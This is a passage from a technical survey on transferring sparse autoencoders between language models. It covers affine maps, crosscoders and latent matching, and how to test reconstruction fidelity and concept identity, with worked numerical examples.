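loss = |T↑(h_A) − h_B|² + |T↓(h_B) − h_A|² + α|T↓(T↑(h_A)) − h_A|² + α|T↑(T↓(h_B)) − h_B|²

Each squared length is averaged over its coordinates. The first two terms penalise each map's errors in predicting the other model's activation. The last two penalise round trips that do not return to the starting point, and Chen and colleagues give them equal weight (α = 1). They fitted the maps on ordinary web text with special tokens masked out. Once the activations were stored, fitting the maps for the Pythia pair took about 1% of the computation needed to train an SAE.

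To test the maps, they started the computation in one model, crossed over, and finished it in the other. The figures are next-token losses, where lower is better:

| Route | Pythia 70m and 160m | GPT-2 small and medium | Gemma 2 2B and 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 3.60 | 3.07 | 2.52 |
| Large model alone | 3.14 | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Small to large | 3.99 | 3.08 | 3.28 |
| Large to small | 4.21 | 3.35 | 2.73 |
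| Small to large and back | 3.62 | 3.07 | 2.53 |
| Large to small and back | 3.29 | 2.81 | 2.66 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the smaller model limits the result. This fits GPT-2, where going from the smaller model to the larger gives a loss of 3.08, almost exactly the smaller model's own. But in the other two pairs, going in this direction gives a higher loss than either model has alone. For Gemma, the loss is 0.92 higher than the 9B model's own, so the probability given to the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.5 on a typical token.

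The round trips from the small model look almost perfect, but they are weak evidence that the two models are similar. The loss directly rewards accurate round trips, and a wider space can store a smaller vector even if the large model's later layers can't use it.

The two maps also turn a source SAE into an SAE for the target. The recipe is to bring the target's activation down, apply the source SAE, and take the reconstruction back up. All the steps outside σ are affine, so they merge into the SAE's own weights. In the notation used for the SAE earlier,

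W′_enc = W_enc P↓

b′_enc = W_enc b↓ + b_enc

W′_dec = P↑ W_dec

b′_dec = P↑ b_dec + b↑

(Chen and colleagues write activations as rows, which reverses the order of the products.) The new SAE has the same number of latents in the same order, so each latent keeps its old label.

In the quarter-turn example, the second network's activation was (−4.2, 3), and the first network's SAE wrongly chose "negation". The correct map down undoes the quarter turn, so the formula changes the encoder vector for "dates" from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6). The score for "dates" is now 0.8 × 4.2 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.16, the same as in the first network and again the highest of the three. The reconstruction, 5.16 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (−4.128, 3.096), is the first network's reconstruction rotated by a quarter turn.

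Real maps are not exact, and even the best-fitted map confines the reconstructions to a flat slice of the large model's space. This is because every vector in the new decoder has passed through P↑, whose inputs have only as many dimensions as the small model is wide. An SAE carried from a model of width 2,048 to one of width 4,096 could use at most half of the larger model's dimensions, however many latents it had.

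The share of variance left unexplained rose from 0.21 for the source SAE in the 2B Gemma model to 0.42 for the transferred SAE in the 9B model. It rose from 0.11 to 0.39 for GPT-2 and from 0.17 to 0.52 for Pythia. These figures compare different models, so we cannot tell how much of the 0.42 is due to the transfer without the figure for an SAE trained on the 9B model itself. The rank limit is only part of the explanation, because errors in the two maps and in the original SAE add to the total, and a well-chosen subspace of that rank could still contain most of the variance.

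In each of the three pairs, both models share a family and a tokeniser. Chen and colleagues leave other families and chat-formatted text to later work. Testing on new kinds of text matters because a map learns only from the activations it was fitted on.

### How far a fitted map reaches

Armstrong and colleagues measured this across all 110 ordered pairs of 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. They collected prompts from nine domains, such as school mathematics, law and programming. For each pair and domain, they fitted a ridge map on 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. They scored each map by R², the share of variance in the activations that its predictions explain. A score of 0 means the map does no better than always predicting the average activation of the domain being tested.

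At middle depth, a map fitted on one domain reached an R² of 0.48 on new prompts from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. R² was negative for 90% of the 72 pairings of a training domain with a different test domain. A single map fitted on all nine domains reached 0.47, almost as good as the nine single-domain maps on their own domains, but a map fitted on eight domains scored −0.62 on the ninth. With only 600 prompts spread over the nine domains, R² fell to 0.27.

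The negative scores exaggerate how badly the map fails. The baseline is the test domain's own average, so a map that gets only that average wrong can score far below zero. This error is the same for every prompt in the domain, so it cancels when a researcher subtracts one group's mean from another's. To find out whether the map preserves a particular direction, we need to check that direction directly.

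Armstrong and colleagues' central result does this. Let V be the scatter matrix of the source activations used to fit the map, the sum of (x − x̄)(x − x̄)ᵀ over the prompts, where x̄ is their average. It records how much the data vary along each direction. Now assume that the two models are related linearly on these prompts and on the prompts that define the tool:

y = Ax + b + noise

where the noise averages to zero whatever x is. Putting this into the ridge solution gives, on average,

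W = A V(V + λI)⁻¹

Take a difference-of-means direction d in the source. Its true counterpart in the target is Ad. The map instead produces Ak, where

k = V(V + λI)⁻¹ d

is the part of d that the data cover. Along an axis where the data have variation s, the map keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of the direction. If s is much larger than λ, almost everything survives. If s is zero, nothing does, however closely the two models correspond. The coverage score is the length that remains:

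c = |k| / |d|

A bound on the angle follows in two steps. The kept and lost fractions along an axis are s/(s + λ) and λ/(s + λ), and their squares add up to at most 1. Hence |k|² + |d − k|² ≤ |d|², so the lost part d − k is no longer than |d|√(1 − c²). Applying A can lengthen it by at most |A|, the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. The sine of the angle θ between the carried direction Ak and the true one Ad is at most the length of the error divided by the length of Ad, which gives

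sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), with κ = |A||d| / |Ad|

The factor κ is at least 1. It is large when A shrinks the tool's direction much more than it shrinks others.

A case in two dimensions makes the numbers concrete. Let the tool point along d = (1, 1), set λ = 1, and let the two models be identical, so that A is the identity and κ = 1. Suppose first that the map's data have variation 99 along the first axis and 0 along the second. The map keeps 99/100 of the first coordinate and none of the second:

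k = (0.99, 0), c = 0.99/1.414 = 0.70

The carried direction lies along the first axis, 45 degrees from (1, 1) and within the bound of 46 degrees. The resulting tool is badly wrong even though the two models are identical, only because the data never varied along the second axis.

Now let the variation be 99 and 9. The second coordinate keeps 9/10 of its value:

k = (0.99, 0.90), c = 1.338/1.414 = 0.95

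The error falls to about 3 degrees, well inside the bound of 19. The second axis still has at most a tenth of the first axis's variation, but the important comparison is between that variation and the penalty.

In the real models, a map fitted only on school mathematics covered the refusal direction with an average c of 0.46. The nine-domain map raised this to 0.88, and adding 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts raised it to 0.995. Even with κ = 1, the error can be as large as 28 degrees at c = 0.88 and about 6 degrees at c = 0.995. Across all maps and pairs, tools with higher coverage tended to work better in the target model.

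Coverage depends on the format of the map's data as well as its subject matter. The nine domains included 600 questions from ARC, a set of school science questions, but coverage was only 0.58 for a direction that marks correct ARC answers. That direction operates on a question followed by a candidate answer, and the map's data contained only questions. Adding candidate answers to the data raised coverage to 0.83.

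The score depends on the target only through the choice of λ. Shuffling the target's activations so that every pair was mismatched would not change c at the same λ. High coverage therefore means that the data could reveal a correspondence along the tool if there is one, but it does not show that one exists. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that, for a fixed map, coverage did not predict which pairs of models would transfer refusal best.

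The linearity assumption has some support. A nonlinear map improved R² by only about 0.05, and fitting separate linear maps to small regions of the data was barely better than using one global map. But a linear map still leaves about half of the target's variance unexplained within a domain. The proposition treats that half as noise unrelated to the source. If part of a concept lies in this unexplained variance, the carried direction will miss it, even at full coverage.

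Adding harmful prompts to the data used to fit the map can also make two models appear to share a concept when they do not. Suppose that all the added prompts are violently worded, and that the source model has a direction for violent wording but none for harm. The source's violence direction will then predict the target's shift from harmless to harmful prompts, so the regression will map one onto the other. The mapped direction may steer refusal well even though the two models represent different concepts. Random control directions would not reveal this, since they do not separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. A map fitted on ordinary questions is less open to this objection, and the refusal direction it mapped still had about half the steering effect of the target's own.

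### Matching separately trained latents

If both models already have SAEs, a researcher can match their latents without aligning the activation spaces. The researcher runs both SAEs on the same text and pairs each source latent with the target latent whose values correlate most strongly with its own across the tokens. The activation spaces can differ in width or rotation because the comparison uses only the latents' values.

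Matching latents between two SAEs assumes that both divide the activations into the same features. *SharedSAE* notes that only a minority of latents can be matched this way, and that separately trained SAEs learn mostly different latents even when only the random seed differs. An unmatched latent is therefore poor evidence that the target model lacks the concept, because the target's SAE may have split the concept into several latents or merged it with another.

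The search itself produces false matches, because the best of 65,000 candidates will correlate somewhat with almost anything. The problem is much worse for latents that rarely fire. If two latents each fire exactly once in the sample, on the same token, their correlation is 1 whatever they represent. Researchers can guard against false matches by requiring a minimum number of firings, choosing the pairs on one set of texts and measuring the correlation on another, and repeating the search with one model's texts shuffled. The search may also match several source latents to the same partner, so a high average correlation need not mean that the two dictionaries match one to one.

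### Training one dictionary for both models

A crosscoder avoids the search by learning a single dictionary for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the idea in a note they described as preliminary. In the version that Jiralerspong and Bricken use, each model has its own encoder and decoder, but the sparse code between them is shared:

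f = σ(average of the two encoders' scores for h_A and h_B)

ĥ_A = D_A f + b_A

ĥ_B = D_B f + b_B

Training reduces the sum of the two reconstruction errors. Each latent has one value and two decoder vectors, one per model, and the two vectors are counterparts. The method works across architectures, but it needs many paired activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs to train a dictionary of 131,072 latents for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

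To see which model a latent serves, researchers compare the lengths of its decoder vectors:

relative norm = |d_A| / (|d_A| + |d_B|)

A value near 0.5 means the latent contributes about equally to both reconstructions, and a value near 1 means it contributes almost only to A's.

This link builds in more agreement than any other because a latent has the same value for both models by definition. Citing its firing on the same tokens as evidence of a shared concept would therefore be circular. A fairer test is to run each encoder alone and compare the resulting codes. *SharedSAE* found that an earlier method had the highest correlations between models when the models selected latents jointly, but fell behind when each model's encoder selected latents alone.

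The training objective also favours shared latents, because a latent that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the loss more than one that helps with only one model's. Jiralerspong and Bricken found that the 500 latents most weighted towards Llama in a standard crosscoder had an average relative norm of 0.89, so even these contributed to Qwen's reconstruction. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues add in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that latents exclusive to one model tend to be hard to interpret.

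Jiralerspong and Bricken address this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model, for instance 5% for Llama, 5% for Qwen and 90% for both. In a synthetic test with known concepts, this recovered more of the concepts that belonged to only one model, but it usually also mislabelled more latents as exclusive. Because the designer chooses how many latents are exclusive, that number cannot measure how different the models are. The number of shared latents in a standard crosscoder doesn't measure how similar they are either.

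A fitted map and a shared dictionary can also be combined. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) gives each model linear maps into and out of a common activation space and trains one SAE there. The SAE left 13% to 15% of the variance unexplained for the four models used to train it, and 11% for OLMo, a model connected without retraining the SAE. These figures are measured in the common space, so they exclude whatever was lost in mapping activations into it. The study therefore also puts the reconstructions back into each model and measures how much its predictions worsen.

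For any of these links, the best protection against built-in agreement is a second link fitted independently of the first. To check their crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a separate linear map between Llama and Qwen and used it to convert each latent's vector from one model to the other. Another language model then judged whether steering one model with the original vector and the other with the converted vector changed their answers in similar ways.

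## Testing reconstruction fidelity

Any of these links produces an SAE that runs on the target model's activations, even if it suits that model poorly. Researchers test its reconstruction fidelity by comparing it with a native SAE on the same text.

### The procedure

The test takes four runs of the target model on the same texts:

1. Run the model unchanged and record its next-token loss. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.
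2. Run it again, but at one layer replace each activation with the carried SAE's reconstruction, so that all later layers work from the reconstruction. Record the loss, the explained variance and the average number of active latents per token.
3. Do the same with a native SAE at the same layer, leaving out the same tokens, if any.
4. Run the model with the activations at that layer set to zero, and record the loss.

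The losses give two measures:

added loss = (loss with the reconstruction) − (intact loss)

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − intact loss)

Current work still uses explained variance and loss-based measures. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports explained variance and loss recovered. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats added loss as the main measure and explained variance as secondary, because explained variance doesn't measure how an error affects later layers. The number of active latents also matters because an SAE can usually reconstruct better by using more of them.

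Comparing the carried SAE with a native SAE separates the error caused by reuse from the error that any SAE of the same size would have. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai et al., 2026) analyses a simplified SAE that keeps a fixed number of directions and drops the rest. Suppose that the source's activations have variance 4 along one axis and 1 along another, and that the SAE keeps only the first axis. Its error is 1. In the target the two variances are swapped, so the carried SAE has an error of 4, while a native SAE would keep the second axis and have an error of 1. Reuse therefore accounts for 3 of the 4 units of error, and no SAE of that size could avoid the remaining unit.

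Explained variance may also not be comparable across papers, because some use a different formula. The usual formula divides the squared error by the activation's squared distance from the average activation. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which presents 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, divides it by the activation's squared length instead, as does *DLM-Scope*. If the average activation has a squared length of 9, the activations' mean squared distance from it is 1, and the mean squared error is 0.4, then the explained variance is 60% by the usual formula (1 − 0.4/1) and 96% by the *Llama Scope* formula (1 − 0.4/10).

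### A worked example from Mistral-7B

Research on carrying SAEs between base and chat models began in 2024 with an experiment on Mistral-7B, by now an old model. The researchers trained one SAE on layer 16 of the base model and another on layer 16 of the chat model, both on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Then they put each SAE into the chat model:

| In place of the activation | Active latents | Explained variance | Loss | Loss recovered |
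|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (model intact) | – | – | 1.70 | 100% |
| Native SAE's reconstruction | 101 | 69.2% | 1.78 | 99.01% |
| Carried SAE's reconstruction | 126 | 60.9% | 1.80 | 98.85% |
| Zeros | – | – | 10.37 | 0% |

For the carried SAE, the loss recovered is (10.37 − 1.80) / (10.37 − 1.70) = 8.57 / 8.67, or 98.8%. For the native SAE it is 8.59 / 8.67, or 99.1%. (The researchers' own percentages differ slightly because they did not round the losses first.) The two SAEs are almost equal by this measure, but the carried SAE leaves 39.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 30.8% for the native SAE, which is 27% more error. It also uses 25% more latents.

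The gap looks so small because of the zeroing baseline. Mistral-7B chooses among 32,000 tokens, and a model that gave each of them the same probability would have a loss of ln 32,000 = 10.37. The loss with zeros is exactly the same, so the scale starts from predictions no better than uniform guessing. Almost any reasonable reconstruction will therefore score above 90%. A score of 95% would still mean an added loss of 0.43, enough to cut the probability of the correct token by about a third. In the stitching experiments described earlier, Gemma 2 2B had a loss 0.16 higher than Gemma 2 9B. An increase of that size would count as 98.2% recovered on Mistral's scale.

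Comparing added losses directly is more informative. The base model's SAE adds 0.10 to the chat model's loss, while the chat model's own SAE adds 0.08. Reuse therefore increases the added loss by about a quarter, or about a sixth when calculated from the unrounded percentages. The difference is much greater in the opposite direction. The chat model's SAE adds 0.28 to the base model's loss, compared with 0.12 for the base model's own SAE, yet it still recovers 96.8% of the loss.

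Explained variance and added loss can rank two SAEs differently. In the chat version of Qwen1.5-0.5B, the carried SAE explained less variance than the native one (59.2% against 76.1%) but increased the loss less (0.24 against 0.43).

### Why variance and loss come apart

Lieberum and colleagues found something similar in a newer model. They had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 answers, then used these to test SAEs trained on the base model and on the chat model. The base SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than the chat SAEs did, but fell further short on explained variance. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses features it already had, and also adds some chat-specific features with little influence on the next token. Missing these new features would lower an SAE's explained variance but hardly raise the loss.

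They present this explanation as speculation. One could test it by adding back only the part of the activation that the native SAE captures and the carried SAE misses, then checking what changes in the model's answers. If the explanation is right, a low added loss does not show that the carried SAE is adequate for studying chat behaviour, because the features it misses may be the ones researchers are looking for.

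Small reconstruction errors can also add a lot of loss. At similar levels of unexplained variance, Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream added more loss than SAEs on the output of a single attention or feed-forward block. They suggest this is because each block contributes only a small part of the stream, so even a large error in its output is a small error overall. The ranking of sites differs in other SAE suites, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* reports the worst recovery for attention outputs. A carried SAE should therefore always be compared with a native one from the same site.

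The choice of text also affects the added loss. He et al. inserted one of their base-model SAEs into layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and of its instruction-tuned version, which they ran on real chat histories. The SAE added 0.162 to the base model's loss but only 0.090 to the tuned model's. They warn that this doesn't mean the SAE suits the tuned model better, since the task may be more robust to errors. The same error adds less loss when the model is more confident in the correct token. For example, if an error lowers the correct token's logit by 0.4 relative to a single rival, a probability of 50% falls to 40% and the loss rises by 0.22, while a probability of 99% falls to 98.5% and the loss rises by only 0.005. A comparison with an SAE trained on the tuned model and run on the same chats would have settled the question, but He et al. trained SAEs only on the base model.

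On text that the model was not trained to predict, the added loss can even be negative. Chat training does not usually teach a model to predict the user's words. On user prompts, the Qwen1.5 chat model had a loss of 4.20 intact and 3.69 with the base SAE, a "recovery" of 104%. *DLM-Scope* found that SAEs in the early layers of a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked tokens over many steps, could also lower its loss. A negative added loss does not mean that the reconstruction is better than perfect, only that the errors happened to help. It is safer to compare the two sets of predictions themselves, for example by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

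KL = Σ p ln(p / q)

where p and q are the probabilities that the model gives each possible next token with and without its own activation in place. This is never negative, and it is zero only if the predictions are identical.

### Where reuse fails

The Mistral figures leave out the roughly 0.2% of tokens whose activations have unusual length. About half of these tokens were the marker that opens each text, and nearly all the rest were line breaks. Including them lowered the carried SAE's explained variance from 60.9% to 32.2%, while the native SAE's stayed at about 69%. For Qwen1.5, the carried SAE's figure fell from 59.2% to −160%. Reconstruction errors at these tokens can also affect later tokens, which attend to earlier ones.

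The researchers improved the base SAE's reconstruction by training it further on only 5 million tokens from the chat model, compared with 800 million for an SAE trained from scratch. Its explained variance rose to 65.4% with the outliers included. But this SAE is no longer simply the base model's SAE applied to the chat model, and the researchers did not check whether its latents were still as interpretable.

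Researchers often leave special tokens out of fidelity scores, which can matter for safety research. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that refusal features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B were most active on the chat markers at the end of the prompt. A fidelity score computed without those markers therefore provides little evidence of how well an autoencoder captures refusal.

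In Gemma v1 2B, reuse failed even without the outliers. The chat model's loss was 3.13 when intact, 3.19 with the native SAE and 10.12 with the base SAE. The base SAE recovered only about 25% of the loss, and its explained variance was −1,499%, so its squared error was about 16 times the variance. It had 219 active latents per token, compared with 60 for the native SAE, and a jump that large is a useful early warning. The researchers attributed the failure to an unusually large difference between the weights of the base and chat models. Lieberum and colleagues' results show that Gemma 2 does not have this problem, so a result for one generation of a model family may not hold for the next.

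Reuse can also fail at one depth and work at others. In *DLM-Scope*, SAEs trained on the base version of the diffusion model Dream-7B were applied to the instruction-tuned version, where they performed almost identically to native SAEs at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23. At layer 27, the deepest one tested, the base SAE added more loss than the native one, and the gap was much larger on answers the tuned model wrote itself. The study suggests that the base SAE lacks directions that the tuned model uses to follow instructions. He and colleagues found that their SAEs carried over to the instruction-tuned Llama at every layer except the last. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but a good result at a middle layer does not guarantee one at the final layer.

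### When the average hides the important direction

Explained variance adds up errors over all directions, so a direction with little variance hardly affects it. If the refusal direction carried 1% of the variance, an SAE that deleted it would lose only one percentage point of explained variance. Researchers interested in a particular direction should therefore measure how well the SAE preserves it. For refusal, one way is to compute the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests, once from the activations (d) and once from their reconstructions (d̂). The cosine similarity between the two, d · d̂ / (|d||d̂|), is 1 if the SAE preserves the direction and 0 if the reconstructed direction is at right angles to the original.

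Yeo and colleagues used cosine similarity to check how well SAEs reconstruct the refusal direction of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They compared the base model's SAEs at layers 12 to 16 with "chat" SAEs, which they made by training the same SAEs further on chat data. On text from the Pile, both sets recovered 96% to 99% of the loss, and Yeo and colleagues describe them as similar. But the base SAEs' reconstruction of the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original, compared with 0.98 for the chat SAEs. This means about 26% of the squared length of the base SAEs' reconstruction was perpendicular to the original direction, compared with 4% for the chat SAEs.

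The losses differed somewhat more than the percentages suggest. Averaged over the five layers, the base SAEs added 0.24 to the loss on the Pile and the chat SAEs added 0.18. On the model's own answers, the base SAEs added four to seven times as much as the chat SAEs, although they still recovered 98% to 99% of the loss. Measuring added loss on those answers would therefore have revealed part of the problem, but not which direction was poorly reconstructed.

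It is unclear what caused the difference in cosine, because the chat SAEs were trained on both the chat model's activations and chat-formatted text, and either could have helped. The Mistral researchers trained both of their SAEs on the Pile, so even the native SAE was not trained on chat-formatted text. On Mistral's own answers, the base SAE raised the loss from 0.16 to 0.49 and the native SAE raised it to 0.46, so the base SAE looked good partly because the native one was poor. *Breaking the Block* (2025) describes a way to train SAEs for chat models on whole dialogues in the model's own chat format. Such an SAE is a fairer native comparison for claims about chat behaviour.

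### Scoring which read-outs survive

Researchers often don't know in advance which direction will matter. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proposes a score that covers many directions at once. It measures how much the predictions of the best read-out change when researchers refit the read-out on the reconstructions. A read-out is a linear predictor of some quantity from the activations, such as a probe for harmful requests.

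Let X be a table of n activations, one per row, and let y hold the value to predict for each. With ridge regression, the predictions are K_X y, where

K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

If X̂ holds the reconstructions, the distortion for the target y is

|K_X y − K_X̂ y|²

The overall score is this quantity summed over a chosen set of targets, divided by the total squared length of the original predictions. The set can cover all directions equally or emphasise particular tasks.

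Deshpande proves that two SAEs with the same squared error and the same number of active latents can preserve different read-outs. To illustrate, suppose two texts have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). One SAE halves the first text's activation and the other halves the second's, so each has a total squared error of 0.25. Let the target y be 1 for the first text and 0 for the second, with ridge penalty nλ = 1. A read-out fitted on the original activations predicts 0.5 for the first text. Refitting it on the first SAE's reconstructions lowers this prediction to 0.2, while refitting it on the second SAE's leaves it at 0.5. If y is instead 1 only for the second text, the prediction for that text stays at 0.5 with the first SAE and falls to 0.2 with the second.

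Deshpande also trained SAEs to do well on this score. On GPT-2 small, adding it to the usual training objective reduced the distortion by 10.6% to 11.4% in three runs without increasing reconstruction error, though about 9% of random targets did noticeably worse. When the model used the new SAEs' reconstructions to complete the sentence about Mary and John, its accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower than with SAEs trained the usual way.

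That last result arises because the score ignores rotation, which refitting a read-out undoes. A reconstruction that rotated every activation by 90 degrees would have zero distortion, even though the model's next layer could not use it, so Deshpande keeps squared error in the training objective. Deshpande does not claim anything about carrying SAEs between models, but the score needs only the target's activations and their reconstructions, so researchers could compute it for both carried and native SAEs. It would complement the added loss, which measures what the model's own later layers can still use.

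### What a good score licenses

If a carried SAE comes close to the native one on these measures, a researcher can use its reconstructions in place of the target's activations at that layer and on that kind of text, but this does not justify assuming that the latents' old labels still apply.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies frozen Gemma Scope 2 SAEs to a model during fine-tuning and interprets any change in the latents as a shift in the model's representations. Because the SAEs are frozen, a change in the latents does mean that the activations have shifted. But if the activations have moved to where the SAEs reconstruct them poorly, the latents that respond may only be the nearest available, like "negation" in the quarter-turn example. Measuring fidelity throughout fine-tuning would reveal poor reconstruction, but good fidelity would not confirm that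 the latents' labels are still correct.

Gupte and colleagues give the mathematical reason. If a dictionary's vectors are at right angles to each other, rotating them within the space they span changes the latents but leaves every reconstruction the same. A concept that gave one latent a value of 5 might, after a 45-degree rotation, give two latents values of about 3.5 each. A probe on all the latents could still find the concept, but a researcher looking at one latent would see only part of it.

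Pythia-160M was trained for five generations, each time on text that the previous generation had written, and a control model was trained for just as long on real text. The original SAE became steadily worse relative to the control. Training it further on each generation restored most of the reconstruction quality. Probes on all the latents also recovered, but probes limited to the most useful one, two or five latents did not. In Gemma 2 2B the results varied between layers, so good reconstruction sometimes occurs without useful latents, but not always.

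A high score also does not show that the dictionary contains the model's real features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Three of the four types of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of which were among the most frequent. On real activations, they trained SAEs with partly random components, for instance by keeping every dictionary vector close to a random starting point. These explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary SAEs. The ratio is 93%, which meets the 90% threshold for explained variance in the medical-model claim above.

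## Testing concept identity

Because good reconstruction cannot confirm a latent's label, researchers have to test concept identity separately, by comparing what makes the feature fire in each model. "The same concept" can be defined in at least three ways, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. **Correlated activations.** Run both models on the same text, record each feature's value on every token, and correlate the two series.
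2. **Overlapping examples.** List the passages that activate each feature most strongly and count how many are on both lists. Labels usually come from such passages, so two features with the same examples would probably get the same label.
3. **A description that predicts.** Write a description of the feature using only the source model, then use it to predict which new texts will activate the feature in the target.

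Two features for different concepts can meet the first two definitions if the concepts tend to occur together, as harm and violent wording often do. The third definition separates them only if the new texts include some that contain one concept without the other, such as the violently worded but harmless question "How do I kill a Python process?" or a polite request for help with forging a prescription, which is harmful.

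Near misses can greatly change the result. Suppose a test uses 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, and 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones are violently worded. A feature that fires on violent wording and nothing else has an AUC of 0.90 for harm, which meets the threshold in the medical-model claim. If violent wording is equally common in both groups, the AUC falls to 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

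### How much agreement to expect by chance

Suppose that two unrelated features each fire on 50 of 1,000 passages. The second fires on 5% of all passages, so it should also fire on about 5% of the first feature's 50. The expected overlap is

50 × 50 / 1,000 = 2.5

with a standard deviation of about 1.5. An overlap of 40 is therefore strong evidence that the features are related. But if each feature fires on 500 passages, the expected overlap is 250. Two such features could agree on half of their passages and have nothing to do with each other.

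Correlation corrects for this. For two features that are either on or off, each firing on n of N passages and both firing on m, it is

r = (m − n²/N) / (n − n²/N)

For the rarer pair, an overlap of 40 gives r = 37.5/47.5 = 0.79. For the more common pair, an overlap of 290 is also about 40 above chance, but r is only 40/250 = 0.16. That overlap is five standard deviations above chance, so the features are almost certainly related, but the relationship is much too weak to call them the same. Researchers should therefore report the strength of the agreement as well as the p-value.

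The same caution applies to the Jaccard index, which divides the number of passages where both features fire by the number where at least one does. By chance, the index would be about 0.03 for the rarer pair and 0.33 for the more common one. These baselines also assume that the researcher chose the pair before counting, rather than finding it by searching through thousands of candidates.

### The ceiling set by a single model

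Even two SAEs trained on the same model differ in many of their latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one feed-forward block of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the latents one to one to maximise average cosine similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

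Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in another SAE fired on fragments inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.10. A researcher with only the second SAE might have concluded that the model had no feature for such citations.

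The ceiling depends on how researchers train the SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents per token, and rose with longer training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE, the share of strictly matched latents was 2% after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference SAE's at 5 million tokens, so good reconstruction does not show that an SAE's latents are reproducible.

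The share of latents that reappear also depends on the matching rule. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared in the others. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the average was about 75%. That is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the dictionaries were half the size, the model was different, and a match required only similar decoder vectors.

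For these reasons, researchers cannot simply reuse a published ceiling. They should train at least two SAEs on the source model and two on the target, all with the same settings, and match the SAEs within each model by the same rule they use between models. A 35% match rate between the models is good if 40% of latents match within each model, but poor if 90% do. The rule has to work both within and between models, which usually means correlating activations, because cosine similarity means little between two models with different coordinates.

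Starting weights can also create false agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same random seed. They think this probably explains an earlier success in matching latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

None of this applies when an SAE trained on a base model is used unchanged on its fine-tuned version, because the latents are then the same for both models.

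A model may still encode the same information when a latent has no counterpart in its SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual unstable latents rarely reappeared across runs, but together they spanned much the same subspace in each run. The SAEs seem to have divided that subspace along different axes. Researchers should therefore train a probe for a concept on the target model's activations before concluding that the model lacks it.

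The unstable latents also mattered less to the model. Removing them from the reconstruction did far less damage than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Automatically written descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of the unstable latents and 11% of the stable ones, and phrases for 4% of the unstable latents and 32% of the stable ones. A latent for a rare string of letters is therefore a poor basis for a claim about two models, because it may not even reappear when the SAE is retrained.

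### When one latent has several counterparts

Feature splitting occurs when one dictionary has a general latent where another, usually larger, has several specific ones. Suppose a "dates" latent in the source fires on 60 of 1,000 passages. The target has separate latents for months, years and weekdays, and each fires on a different 20 of those 60 passages. Each correlates with the "dates" latent at only 0.57, so a threshold of 0.7 would reject all three. But a rule that fires whenever any of the three does would agree with "dates" on every passage.

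A related problem is absorption. Paulo and Belrose describe a general latent for words that start with L and a specific one for the token "lion". The general latent may not activate on "lion" because the specific one already covers it. A test of concept identity would count this as a miss, even though the SAE has represented the word.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how much one-to-one matching loses. An attribution graph records how strongly each latent at one layer influences each latent at a later one. Li trained SAEs from six random seeds on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M and tried to rebuild one seed's graph from another's. A score of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 is no better than a graph with no connections. One-to-one matching scored 0.22, while writing each latent's vectors as a combination of a few vectors from the other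 seed scored 0.57. Only 20% of decoder vectors needed just one counterpart.

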